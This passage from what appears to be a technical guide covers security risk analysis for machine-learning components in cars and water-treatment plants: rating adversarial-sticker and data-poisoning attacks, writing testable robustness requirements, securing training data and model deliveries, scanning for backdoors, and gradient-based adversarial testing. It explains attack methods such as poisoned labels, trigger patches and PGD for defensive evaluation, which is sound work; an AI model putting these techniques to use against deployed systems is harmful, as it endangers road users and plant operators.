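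A damage scenario describes harm to road users without naming an attack technique, for example "the car accelerates from 30 to 80 km/h in a residential street". The team rates the harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The rating depends on what the car does with the model's output. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit trial by the supplier ZF, a testing company and Germany's information security office. It gives low safety relevance to an assistant that only displays signs, but suggests the lowest of ISO 26262's four risk levels if the assistant's output also helps to regulate speed. In the example here, the speed control follows the sign without asking the driver, so a pedestrian could die and the safety impact is severe.

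A threat scenario states which property of which asset the attacker violates, such as "the integrity of the camera's view of a speed-limit sign is lost". The attacker's technique belongs in the attack path, the sequence of steps that leads to that violation. Keeping the two separate lets analysts compare several techniques within one scenario. Stickers are one such technique, but *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also cites experiments in which projected light changed how a system read a sign. Unlike a sticker, projected light leaves nothing behind for the road authority to find.

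In the sticker attack, the attacker builds or obtains a model similar to the target, computes a pattern, prints it and attaches it to a sign. In the poisoning attack, the attacker gets altered images into data the supplier uses, waits for the supplier to train on them, and later puts the trigger on a sign.

### Rating the sticker and the poisoned data

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack path is. The simplest uses only the attack vector, rating network access high, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) applies this method to attacks that enter a car over Bluetooth, where it makes sense that an attack is easier when it can be done from further away. The method does not suit the sticker attack, because the attacker must touch a sign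 but never touches the car, and can be in another country when it drives past. A team that classes this attack as physical will give it the lowest rating regardless of how robust the model is.

The attack-potential method is more useful because it adds up points for what the attacker needs. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
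|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

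A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives these levels risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2, respectively. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the most feasible one usually determines the scenario's feasibility rating.

The ratings below are judgements for the example, and another team could defend different ones.

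| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, computed on the supplier's own model | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 | Low | 3 |
| Sticker, computed on a substitute model | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Sticker, copied from a published attack | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 5 |
| Poisoned public data set, preparation time only | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | Medium | 4 |
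| Poisoned public data set, waiting time included | 19 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 32 | Very low | 2 |
| Poisoned labels, from a labelling contractor | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High | 5 |

The first two rows describe the same printed vinyl sticker. An attacker can design it on a substitute model trained on public photographs, without confidential information or access to the car. A team that knows adversarial examples from white-box research will assume that the attacker needs the weights, and will award 11 points because the supplier keeps them strictly confidential. Those points are justified only if someone has shown that stickers designed on substitute models fail on this unit.

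The window of opportunity is also hard to rate because it measures access to the item, and this attack involves none. The table uses "easy" for reaching a roadside sign at night, but a team could argue for "unlimited" because anyone can also buy a camera unit and experiment at home. Breier and Hou report a complaint from within the industry that analysts interpret this factor very differently.

The time factor is hard to score for poisoning attacks. Preparing the images may take a few weeks, but the supplier might not train on them for a year. If the team counts the wait, the attack path's feasibility rating drops from medium to very low, although waiting takes the attacker no effort. It is more sensible to count only the time the attacker spends working. Scales also differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists 10 points for up to six months, where the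 standard's example has 17. A company should choose one scale and record which periods count towards the attack time.

Pavlitska and colleagues rate a comparable sticker, placed on a vehicle so that the model sees an empty road, as medium because it "needs physical proximity". They rate poisoned training images as high because of "easy injection". They do not break either rating into factors. Injection is easy for the contractor in the last row but much harder for an outsider, who must first find out which data the supplier uses, so the rating depends most on an unstated assumption about who the attacker is.

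Measuring the effort would be better than estimating it, but the one attempt here shows how hard that is. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) poisoned half the training data of a German street-sign classifier, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. Training with the attack took 17 minutes on a home computer, which supports the value of zero for equipment. They concluded that computing time, hardware and number of steps could not be combined into one value for effort. Their measurement also leaves out the hard part, getting the poisoned images into someone else's training data. A classifier that is right 6% of the time would fail the first accuracy test, so a real attacker would poison far fewer images.

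None of the five factors measures how often the attack works. This hardly matters for a break-in through a debug port, because the attacker can try again. It matters a great deal for a sticker computed on a substitute for the real unit, where ignoring the success rate can overestimate or underestimate the threat. The sticker may fail on the real unit, but if it works on even a small share of approaching cars, the attacker can leave it in place while thousands drive past.

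### What the rating is allowed to assume

An obvious objection is that an attacker could put up a fake "80" sign instead of computing an adversarial sticker. Breier and Hou make this precise by defining one path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. A dominated path cannot raise the risk while the easier path remains open. The fake sign scores about 1 point, so it dominates the sticker if the damage is the same.

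For an attack at a single junction on a single evening, replacing the speed limit sign with a wrong one is probably a better choice for the attacker than putting a sticker on the real sign. Over weeks the sticker works better, because people who take it for graffiti can leave it up for months, while other road users and the authority will notice a wrong limit. Comparing the two attacks still helps the team choose a treatment. Checking each sign against the limit stored in the car's map catches both attacks wherever the map is right, so the team should consider that check before paying for a more robust model.

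The same two researchers propose a rule for attacks on chips that carries over well to models. A low feasibility rating is a claim that the component resists the attack, and that claim needs evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on the impact and on whether a successful attack extends beyond one unit. If the impact is severe and all units share the asset, the TARA team must be able to review test results from production-representative hardware. A supplier's summary is not enough, and a description of the defences alone is not evidence. The sign recogniser's weights are identical in every car of the series, so under this rule the car maker rates the feasibility of the sticker attack as high until it has seen attack test results.

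The team then decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by never letting a sign raise the car's speed automatically, reduce it with a map check or a more robust model, share it by contract, or retain it and record why. For each risk it chooses to reduce, the team writes a security goal, such as "a manipulated sign shall not cause the car to exceed the legal limit", and derives requirements for the components from that goal.

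### A shorter analysis for the plant detector

IEC 62443-4-1 requires the company that builds the water-treatment detector to keep a threat model instead of a TARA. The model shows the product's data flows, trust boundaries, data stores, ports and third-party parts. It also lists possible threats, each with a mitigation and a severity from a scoring system such as CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System). The company must review the model at least once a year.

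The detector's diagram should show the path from the historian back into training as well as the conventional path from the sensors to the operator's alarm, because the same readings serve as input today and as training data at the next retraining. The model file and the alarm threshold should appear as data stores. The threats to list are readings falsified to hide an overdose of a chemical, slightly abnormal readings fed in before a retraining, and false alarms that wear the operators down.

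CVSS does not help much in ranking these threats. Its exploitability score combines the attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. It has no separate term for the attacker's knowledge of the process, which can determine whether they are able to falsify readings convincingly.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a simulation of a car's lane keeping in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026). The attacker recorded normal network traffic and fitted a standard time-series model to it. The attacker then replaced one sensor value, the car's distance from the lane centre, with the model's prediction plus a slowly growing offset. The controller steered to correct an error that did not exist. The car ended up 1.25 metres off course, past the lane edge at 0.9 metres, and was outside the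 lane for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. Seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of normal samples, flagged at most 2.4% of the attacked ones.

An attacker with the full design documents did no better than one working from recordings. Yet the attack-potential method gives the design-based attack 21 points (low feasibility) and the recording-based attack 8 (high), mainly because the first requires more knowledge, but also more time and expertise. The simulated vehicle was small and slow, and each result averages only three runs. A plant also has more overlapping sensors, so an attacker there may have to falsify several readings at once. But a plant's data historian can hold years of recordings, and anyone who can read it has the data to build a model of normal behaviour. The detector's threat model should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the system normally behaves.

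ud din and Ahmed also point out that the standard risk value ignores detection. Their hidden attack scored 5, and so did crude random values that most of the monitors caught almost every time. They propose multiplying by the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses, which leaves the hidden attack at 4.91 and brings the random values down to 1.01. In the plant, that correction would be risky to use. The detector is itself the target, and a measured detection rate holds only for the attacks someone has tried against it.

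### Automating the analysis with language models

A vehicle can have hundreds of threat scenarios, and analysts usually build an attack tree for each one by hand. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, which automates this step. The user supplies a threat scenario, with its entry points and target, and a machine-readable description of the components, with their hardware, software versions, interfaces and connections.

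An ordinary graph search first finds every route from entry to target and discards the components that are not on one. The program then cuts each route into pieces, each consisting of one component and its connections, so that the language model does not have to reason about the whole car at once. Three agents built on GPT-4 do the rest. The first, fine-tuned on expert attack trees, proposes attack methods for each piece. The second joins the pieces into a tree and sends back those that do not fit together. The third looks up similar past ratings, then rates every step on the five factors and computes the risk.

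The system's developers used it in four vehicle projects: the body controllers (which run functions such as door locks) of two cars, one cockpit computer and one keyless entry system. The two body controllers were designed with the same layout, but their attack trees differed because one car's gateway ran an outdated encryption library and the other's had an open debug port. Testers then worked from the trees, and the developers report that penetration testing confirmed 11 attack paths. Nine is a fairer count, because in the other two the testers connected to a debug port but could not read the protected firmware.

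Seven security professionals also built trees for these four systems, as well as for a drone and a ship's chart display, and then graded the results on a four-point scale. DefenseWeaver averaged 2.73 for novelty against 1.33 for the experts, and 3.71 against 2.58 for matching the actual configuration. It took about 26 seconds per tree, while the experts took 36 minutes. The group was small and its members graded their own trees alongside DefenseWeaver's, but the gap in speed is too large for either to explain. The car maker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES use the system, which had produced more than 8,200 trees by the time of the paper. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model would probably do better.

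The evidence is much thinner for threats to a model. None of the four projects targeted a trained model, its data or its camera input. Users must supply the threat scenarios themselves, so the system produces no tree for a sticker attack unless the team has already thought of one. The description format covers hardware, software, channels and interfaces. To represent a sticker attack, someone would have to enter the road sign as a component and the light between sign and lens as a channel. A supplier's labelling contractor would have to be added in a similar way. Yang and colleagues did not try this, but it could work, since the system found an attack on the keyless entry from a one-sentence note about a new radio module.

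The scoring also has a flaw that particularly affects machine learning attacks. When an attack takes several steps in sequence, the program keeps the highest score for each factor instead of adding up the time. If an attacker needs a week to train a substitute model, a week to compute the sticker and a week to try it outdoors, the path counts as one week and gets 1 point instead of 4.

### Writing the requirement

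Suppose the car maker writes into the supplier contract: "The sign recogniser shall be robust against adversarial attacks." No test can settle whether the supplier has met this requirement, because the requirement does not specify what the attacker may do. The supplier can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and the car maker can reject any good result by naming a stronger attack.

Alagarswamy and colleagues started with a vague requirement that performance "shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error". To test it on a sign classifier, they required more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain. The classifier failed, reaching 79% on 2,580 images with simulated rain. When they replaced the rain with a standard optimisation attack on the image pixels, accuracy fell to 21%. They say that attacks in the physical world are a greater threat than pixel attacks and matter more for testing.

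Safety engineers already have a good method for deriving such numbers. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) starts with how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable and works out what that means for a single sign. He uses the number of video frames the car needs for a decision, and the distance it needs to brake comfortably, to derive a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Another requirement sets a minimum score across listed grades of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscured signs and damaged signs.

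A requirement can include numbers and still be unclear. Another of his requirements is that where no stop sign exists, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this would allow a component that falsely detects stop signs in 98% of frames to pass.

The derivation also contains no attacker, and adding one changes more than the list of conditions. Missing one frame in 20 is harmless if the misses are scattered, because the next frame corrects them. A sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach and can spoil every frame. So the requirement should count approaches. For the sticker threat it could look like this, with numbers that a real project would have to justify:

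| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The unit reports a limit at least 20 km/h above the posted one for long enough that the speed control acts on it |
| Access and effort | The attacker owns one unit of the series and sees its outputs but not its parameters; 10,000 queries and one week of computing per sticker |
| Permitted changes | Printed stickers on at most 10% of the sign's face, with the number still legible to a driver |
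| Operating conditions | Approaches from 80 metres at 30 to 50 km/h, in daylight, dusk and rain, in stated proportions |
| Metric | Attack success rate: the share of approaches in which the attacker reaches the goal |
| Limit | Below 5%, shown with 95% confidence |

Each row prevents a dispute about the test. Without the first row, a unit that reads "30" as "no entry" might count as a failure, although the car would not speed up. Without the third, a tester could cover the whole sign. The access row deserves the most thought, because it should match the attack path that the TARA rated highest. In this example, the attacker on that path does not have the model's weights, so the car maker can run the test on a purchased unit even if the supplier discloses nothing.

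The limit is the hardest part of the requirement to justify, because nobody knows how often cars will encounter an attack. If 1,000 cars of the series pass one sticker in a day, a 5% success rate still causes about 50 wrong accelerations. A limit on the unit therefore makes sense only together with a requirement on the whole car, such as the map check. The team should also record which threat scenario the requirement came from, so that it can reopen the requirement when someone publishes a new attack on this family of units.

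### How many trials a limit needs

If the true attack success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all end without a success for the attacker is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials to make such a clean result unlikely if the claim were false:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For a limit of 5%, the smallest $n$ is 59, since $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. A limit of 1% requires 299 trials, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The team can estimate $n$ by dividing three by the limit.

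These numbers apply only if no attack succeeds, and a good unit can fail that test by chance. If the attacker's true success rate is 1%, well below the 5% limit, at least one attack will succeed in 59 trials about 45% of the time. A plan that allows one success needs 93 trials for the 5% limit and would pass the same unit about three-quarters of the time. The team has to choose its plan before testing. If it runs 59 trials, sees one success and then adds 34 more, the chance of passing a unit whose true rate is exactly 5% rises to about 7.5%.

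The trials must be independent. An approach from 80 metres at 50 km/h lasts almost six seconds and yields about 170 frames at 30 frames per second, but it counts as one trial. Driving past the same sticker 59 times gives evidence about that sticker only. To support a claim about all stickers this attacker could make, each trial needs a newly computed sticker, with the sign and the conditions drawn at random from the stated mix. At a week of computing per sticker, 59 trials take more than a year of machine time, though several machines can share the work.

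Even then, the result covers only attacks made in the same way, because the calculation applies only to further trials drawn from the same source. In the audit trial, 2,580 images put the classifier's accuracy in simulated rain within about 1.6 percentage points of 79%. Its accuracy under attack was 21%, which no number of additional rain images would have revealed. Similarly, 59 trials without a successful attack do not measure the success rate of a better search method, a projector instead of a sticker, or an attacker who has obtained the weights. Testing five different attacks 59 times each takes about as many trials as testing one attack 299 times, and is usually more useful.

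## Securing training data, models and supplier deliveries

The threat analysis rated poisoned labels from a labelling contractor as highly feasible. Sticker trials on the finished camera unit would probably not reveal them, because the tester doesn't know what triggers the resulting backdoor. The supplier therefore has to protect the data and the model before and during training, and the car maker has to check what it can before accepting the delivery.

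### From the road to the car

A supplier's survey car photographs a "30" sign and uploads the image to storage. A contractor draws a box around the sign and selects "speed limit 30" from a menu. An engineer merges the image with others from a public data set, and a script makes cropped, darkened and tilted copies for training.

An attacker can interfere at every step. They can put yellow squares on real signs along the survey route, replace files in storage, label images with the wrong class, or publish altered images in the public set. They can also change the script so that it stamps a yellow square on one copy in 200 and changes the label. The script change is hard to find afterwards because the stored photographs are all clean.

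Someone can tamper with the model's weights at several stages. The supplier downloads a pre-trained model from a public hub and trains it further on its own images of signs. It then compresses the result to fit the chip, for example by rounding each weight to 8 bits, and packs it with the camera software into a file that the factory installs. The downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. Anyone with write access to the training server can edit the weights, and a manipulated compression tool can change them after the last accuracy test. Someone can also swap the file during delivery to the car maker or later through the update channel.

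### Controls on the data

Dataset versioning relies on hashes, which are short file fingerprints that change if even one bit of the file changes. The supplier computes a hash for every image and label file and saves the list as a numbered version, and each training run records the version it used. If someone swaps an image later, its hash no longer matches, but this check can't detect an image that was poisoned before the supplier froze the version. The training script also needs a version and a hash.

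A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it and which tools processed it. The record does not detect attacks by itself, but if the supplier learns that an attacker took over one labelling account, the supplier can use it to remove that account's labels and retrain without suspecting all the other labels.

Access control limits what one labeller can do. The supplier can assign images at random, lock finished batches, and have a second company label the classes that matter most for safety. Its own staff can also relabel a random sample. By the same arithmetic as for the sticker trials, if one label in 1,000 is wrong, staff must check 2,995 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. Honest mistakes are probably more common than that, so the audit should look for patterns, such as one account that keeps labelling "30" as "80". Relabelling misses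 attacks that alter the picture but leave the label correct.

### Controls on the model

*Sentry* describes how to sign a model with Sigstore, a framework for signing software. Sigstore computes the file's hash, signs the hash, and records the signature and the signer's identity in a log (*Sentry* (2025)). A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is clean, because a supplier that has unknowingly trained a backdoor into it will still sign it.

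A signature may also be on the wrong file, because signing a model's original weights does not cover the compressed file that people run, which a third party has usually made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models on the Hugging Face hub. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to rebuild the file and compare it bit for bit. In a trial on four of the repositories, rebuilding from the published details reproduced none of the 4-bit files. With two missing settings filled in, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors.

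A rough comparison would not be enough, because untampered rebuilds differ slightly from one compiler setting to another. Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from that variation. A targeted edit escaped their statistical check. Camera models go through a chip maker's tool instead, which leaves much the same gap. The supplier should record the tool's version, its settings and any calibration images, and sign that record together with the compressed file.

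The signature should cover the whole delivery. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), projects commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and leave templates and metadata open to change. In the camera unit, a small text file may map output 7 to "speed limit 30". Anyone who swaps two lines in that file can make the unit report 80 instead of 30 without changing the weights.

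A build provenance record describes how the supplier produced the model. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that under SLSA, a framework for supply-chain security, the record contains the identity of the build system, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of all inputs. Such a record would reveal that an engineer had trained a model on a private laptop. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that it does not cover the route from the build system to the customer. The car maker should therefore check the hashes again on arrival and just before installation.

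A bill of materials lists the components of a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum fields for AI systems, which add to the usual ones for software. For a model they include the producer, the hash and the lineage, meaning the earlier model it was developed from. For a data set they include the hash, the origin and the labelling steps. The fields are voluntary, and the group warns that a bill of materials is not sufficient on its own. It is most useful when researchers find a backdoor in a public model, because the car maker can then look up which camera units contain that model. But someone filling in the bill without access to a model file may enter its hash as "unknown", and a reseller of someone else's model could easily do that unless the contract rules it out.

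Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models in the PyTorch library, can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker could therefore use a downloaded model to take over the training server before anyone tests it. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by holding only numbers and a description of their layout. A team that needs a pickle file should convert it to one of these formats on an isolated machine. Conversion removes malicious code, but it leaves in place any weights that an attacker has altered to make the model misbehave.

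A supplier using a pre-trained model should pin an exact version, check the publisher's hash or signature, load the file safely and scan it for backdoors. Further training on clean images may weaken a backdoor, but the supplier should not rely on it to remove one.

### When the supplier keeps its weights and data secret

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a car maker and its supplier set out their security work in a cybersecurity interface agreement. Only the supplier can audit labels, run poisoning tests or scan weights, unless both sides let an independent laboratory do so under a confidentiality agreement. The car maker can ask for evidence of these checks and for enough access to run its own.

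| Demand in the agreement | Reason | Fallback if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack specifications for each threat | Both companies test against the same attacker | The car maker writes its own and tests purchased units |
| Test reports with all trials, including failures, and the hash of the tested file | Evidence for the ratings in the TARA | Feasibility stays rated high |
| Query access: a development unit that accepts recorded video and returns classes and confidence values | Thousands of repeatable tests a day | Signs shown on a screen, or test drives |
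| Raw candidate detections and the number of training examples per class | A backdoor scan without the weights | A scan by an independent laboratory |
| Notice of every retraining, with new hashes and a list of changed data | Old attack results may no longer hold | Comparison of old and new units by replay |

Query access matters most for daily work. Suppliers may reasonably worry that it helps someone copy the model, but they can restrict the development unit to named staff and log its use.

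A buyer that gets no cooperation from the supplier can still attack purchased units with printed signs and replay a fixed set of recorded drives on every delivery. If the outputs change while the version number stays the same, the supplier has probably changed the model or the software around it without notice.

The buyer can also stick common shapes on signs and look for one that always produces the same wrong answer. This finds only crude backdoors, because even a patch of 10 by 10 squares in two colours has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, too many to try one by one.

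### Testing resistance to poisoning

CEN and CENELEC devote less than a page of their draft standard to testing resistance to poisoning, so the supplier will have to design most of the test.

The supplier contaminates a known share of the training data, retrains the model and compares it with models trained on clean data. For the sign recogniser, it first trains on clean data at least three times with different random seeds, because clean runs differ from one another and a drop in performance smaller than that difference means little. The supplier then adds a yellow square to 0.1% of the training images, labels them "80" and retrains, and repeats this at 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Testing one trigger with three seeds at each of these four levels takes 12 more training runs.

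At each level, the supplier measures accuracy on clean test images to check whether an ordinary test would have revealed a problem. It also measures the attack success rate on "30" signs that carry the square. The supplier must test the clean models on the same marked signs. If they misread 4% of the signs because the square covers part of the number, the backdoor did not cause those errors.

The most useful result is the smallest share of poisoned images at which the attack works. If 0.5% is enough in a set of 100,000 images, the attacker needs 500, and the supplier can then check whether one labeller could place that many. In a second round, the supplier should run the poisoned data through its normal checks, done by people who don't know which images are poisoned, and count how many poisoned images the checks miss.

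### The plant detector and contaminated training data

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026) contaminated the training data of 11 plant detectors. They used SWaT, a set of recordings from a water-treatment testbed in normal operation and under attack. After cleaning, the main data set had 449,919 readings of 44 process values each, and 12.14% of the readings came from attack periods. They used 70% of the readings for training, 15% for setting the alarm threshold and 15% for testing. The detectors learned only from the normal readings in the training portion, about 277,000.

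The study contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack readings to the supposedly normal data. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. Feature noise slightly disturbs some of the normal readings without adding any. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data. Three seeds for each combination gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

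The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of attack readings that raise an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Attack readings missed, clean data | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Neural network's error in reconstructing 30 readings in sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
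| LOF | Local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| AE | Neural network's error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after reducing the data to its main linear patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
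| HBOS | How rare each value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| IForest | How quickly random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage. At 1%, or roughly 2,800 readings, LOF fell from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and LSTM-AE from 0.881 to 0.440. The simpler neural network, AE, declined gradually to 0.566 at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection also hurt LOF, KNN and ABOD, but mostly at higher levels. Feature noise had little effect, though it was weak and tested at only one strength.

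The difference makes sense because KNN compares a new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few planted attack readings make a similar attack look normal. PCA fits patterns to the whole data set, so 2,800 readings among 277,000 barely change them.

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that PCA and SVM offer the best balance. That is reasonable for a plant whose operators can't be sure its historian data is clean, but on clean data PCA misses 31% of attack readings, while LOF misses only 14%. IForest's performance did not decline, but it was among the weakest from the start.

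The large losses probably apply to a narrower case than the table suggests. For every detector except LSTM-AE, the data were split randomly, so readings from the same attack, perhaps seconds apart, could end up in both the training and test sets. The planted readings therefore came largely from the same attacks that the detector later had to find. This matches an attacker who rehearses an attack before the detector is retrained, which is a real threat to this plant, but it shows little about other kinds of attack.

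In another respect, the experiment's conditions were more favourable than those in most plants, because it set alarm thresholds using clean data with labelled attacks, which few plants have. It also covered only one testbed and did not test optimised poisoning. An integrator should repeat it on the plant's own data, which would take little computing time. Based on the reported training times, all 36 contaminated runs would take less than a minute for PCA and under three hours for KNN.

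### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scan looks for a backdoor in a finished model without knowing what triggers it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied these scans in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods.

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast and works best on small models when the scanner has similar models to compare against. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports over 97% accuracy on its own benchmark, using only the last layer's parameters and taking about one millisecond per model. A supplier could run such a scan on every build.

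Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. A common form solves this problem for each possible wrong answer $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\,x_i + m\,p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ determines how strongly it covers each pixel of the clean images $x_i$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks. The search resembles an evasion attack, except that one pattern has to work on many images. If a tiny pattern makes the model classify almost every sign as "80", the model is suspect.

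Searching for backdoors is much harder in models that also locate objects, because the scanner has to try many combinations of victim, target and position. Older scanners took about 50 hours per model in one TrojAI round. The ODSCAN method took a few hundred seconds and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, 290 of which had backdoors.

That figure did not hold for a different kind of backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN on triggers that disrupt the whole scene, for example by making all objects vanish. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, including the half that had backdoors, so its accuracy was 50%.

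The paper's own method, DistScan, doesn't need the model's weights. It runs clean images through the model and counts the classes among the raw candidate detections, before the software removes duplicates. It then compares the class proportions in those detections with the proportions in the training data, because a backdoor tends to make the two differ. DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy on 288 models. The agreement above calls for raw detections and class counts because DistScan needs both.

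The percentage is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose each alarm threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they tested. They also kept only backdoors that almost completely disabled detection when the trigger appeared. On 360 further models with other attacks and designs, DistScan had an average AUROC of 0.87, where AUROC is the chance that the scanner ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A backdoor that changes only "30" to "80" might shift the class counts very little.

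TrojAI found other limits to backdoor detection. Clean models can have "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that a small pattern can exploit, and these cause false alarms. Detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on. Weak backdoors, which work only some of the time, can also be harder to find. On 12 language models with such backdoors, one leading detector's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing, though on another set of language models the drop was typically small.

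The test pools also contained a far higher share of backdoored models than a car maker will see. If one delivery in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 94% of backdoors but wrongly flags 6% of clean models, only about one alarm in 65 will be real. An alarm should therefore lead to further checks, starting with whether the pattern the scanner found works as a printed sticker on a sign.

If a delivered model contains a backdoor, the car maker should refuse it, whether the weakness is deliberate or accidental. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely as an unsolved problem, so a repaired model may still contain part of it. It is safer to retrain from a data version and a starting model that the supplier can vouch for, which is possible only if the supplier kept the records.

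## Adversarial testing of the model

Poisoning tests and backdoor scans can reveal whether someone has already tampered with a model. A model that no one has tampered with can still misread a sign with a sticker on it, and testers have to attack it to find out how easily. They start with the sign recogniser in a laboratory, without the map check or the speed control. Each trial takes few resources there, so they can try thousands of attacks and repeat only the successful ones in the car.

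The team chooses attacks that fit the requirement, checks that they work at all, runs them, reports the worst result and sorts the failures by cause.

### Choosing attacks from the requirement

The sticker requirement gives the attacker a purchased unit and 10,000 queries but not the parameters, and that already decides much of the list.

| Attack | What the tester needs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
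| Projected gradient descent | The parameters | Quick test of every new model |
| AutoAttack | The parameters | Check on a claimed defence, comparison with published models |
| Optimised patch | The parameters of the model or a substitute | Stickers and projected light |
| Query-based attack | Outputs only | Purchased units, check on the gradient attacks |
| Transfer attack | A substitute model, and the real unit for the final trial | The sticker path that the TARA rated highest |

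A car maker testing purchased units can use only query-based and transfer attacks. The supplier has the model's parameters and should also run white-box attacks, because they are faster and usually stronger. A successful white-box attack gives the supplier a pattern to try on the sealed unit, but it doesn't breach this requirement.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in many small steps, each of which should raise the loss:

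$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The common version uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and moves every pixel value by the step size $\eta$. The projection $P$ then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

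Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker may change each by up to 0.03, and the step size is 0.01. Three values are 0.500, 0.200 and 0.995, with gradients of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1. The first step gives 0.510, 0.190 and 1.005, and the projection reduces the last to 1. If the gradients' signs stay the same, the first value reaches its upper limit of 0.530 after three steps.

PGD is sensitive to its settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so an iteration count, even one as high as 1,000, is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the maximum permitted change to the input. When progress slows, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found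 so far.

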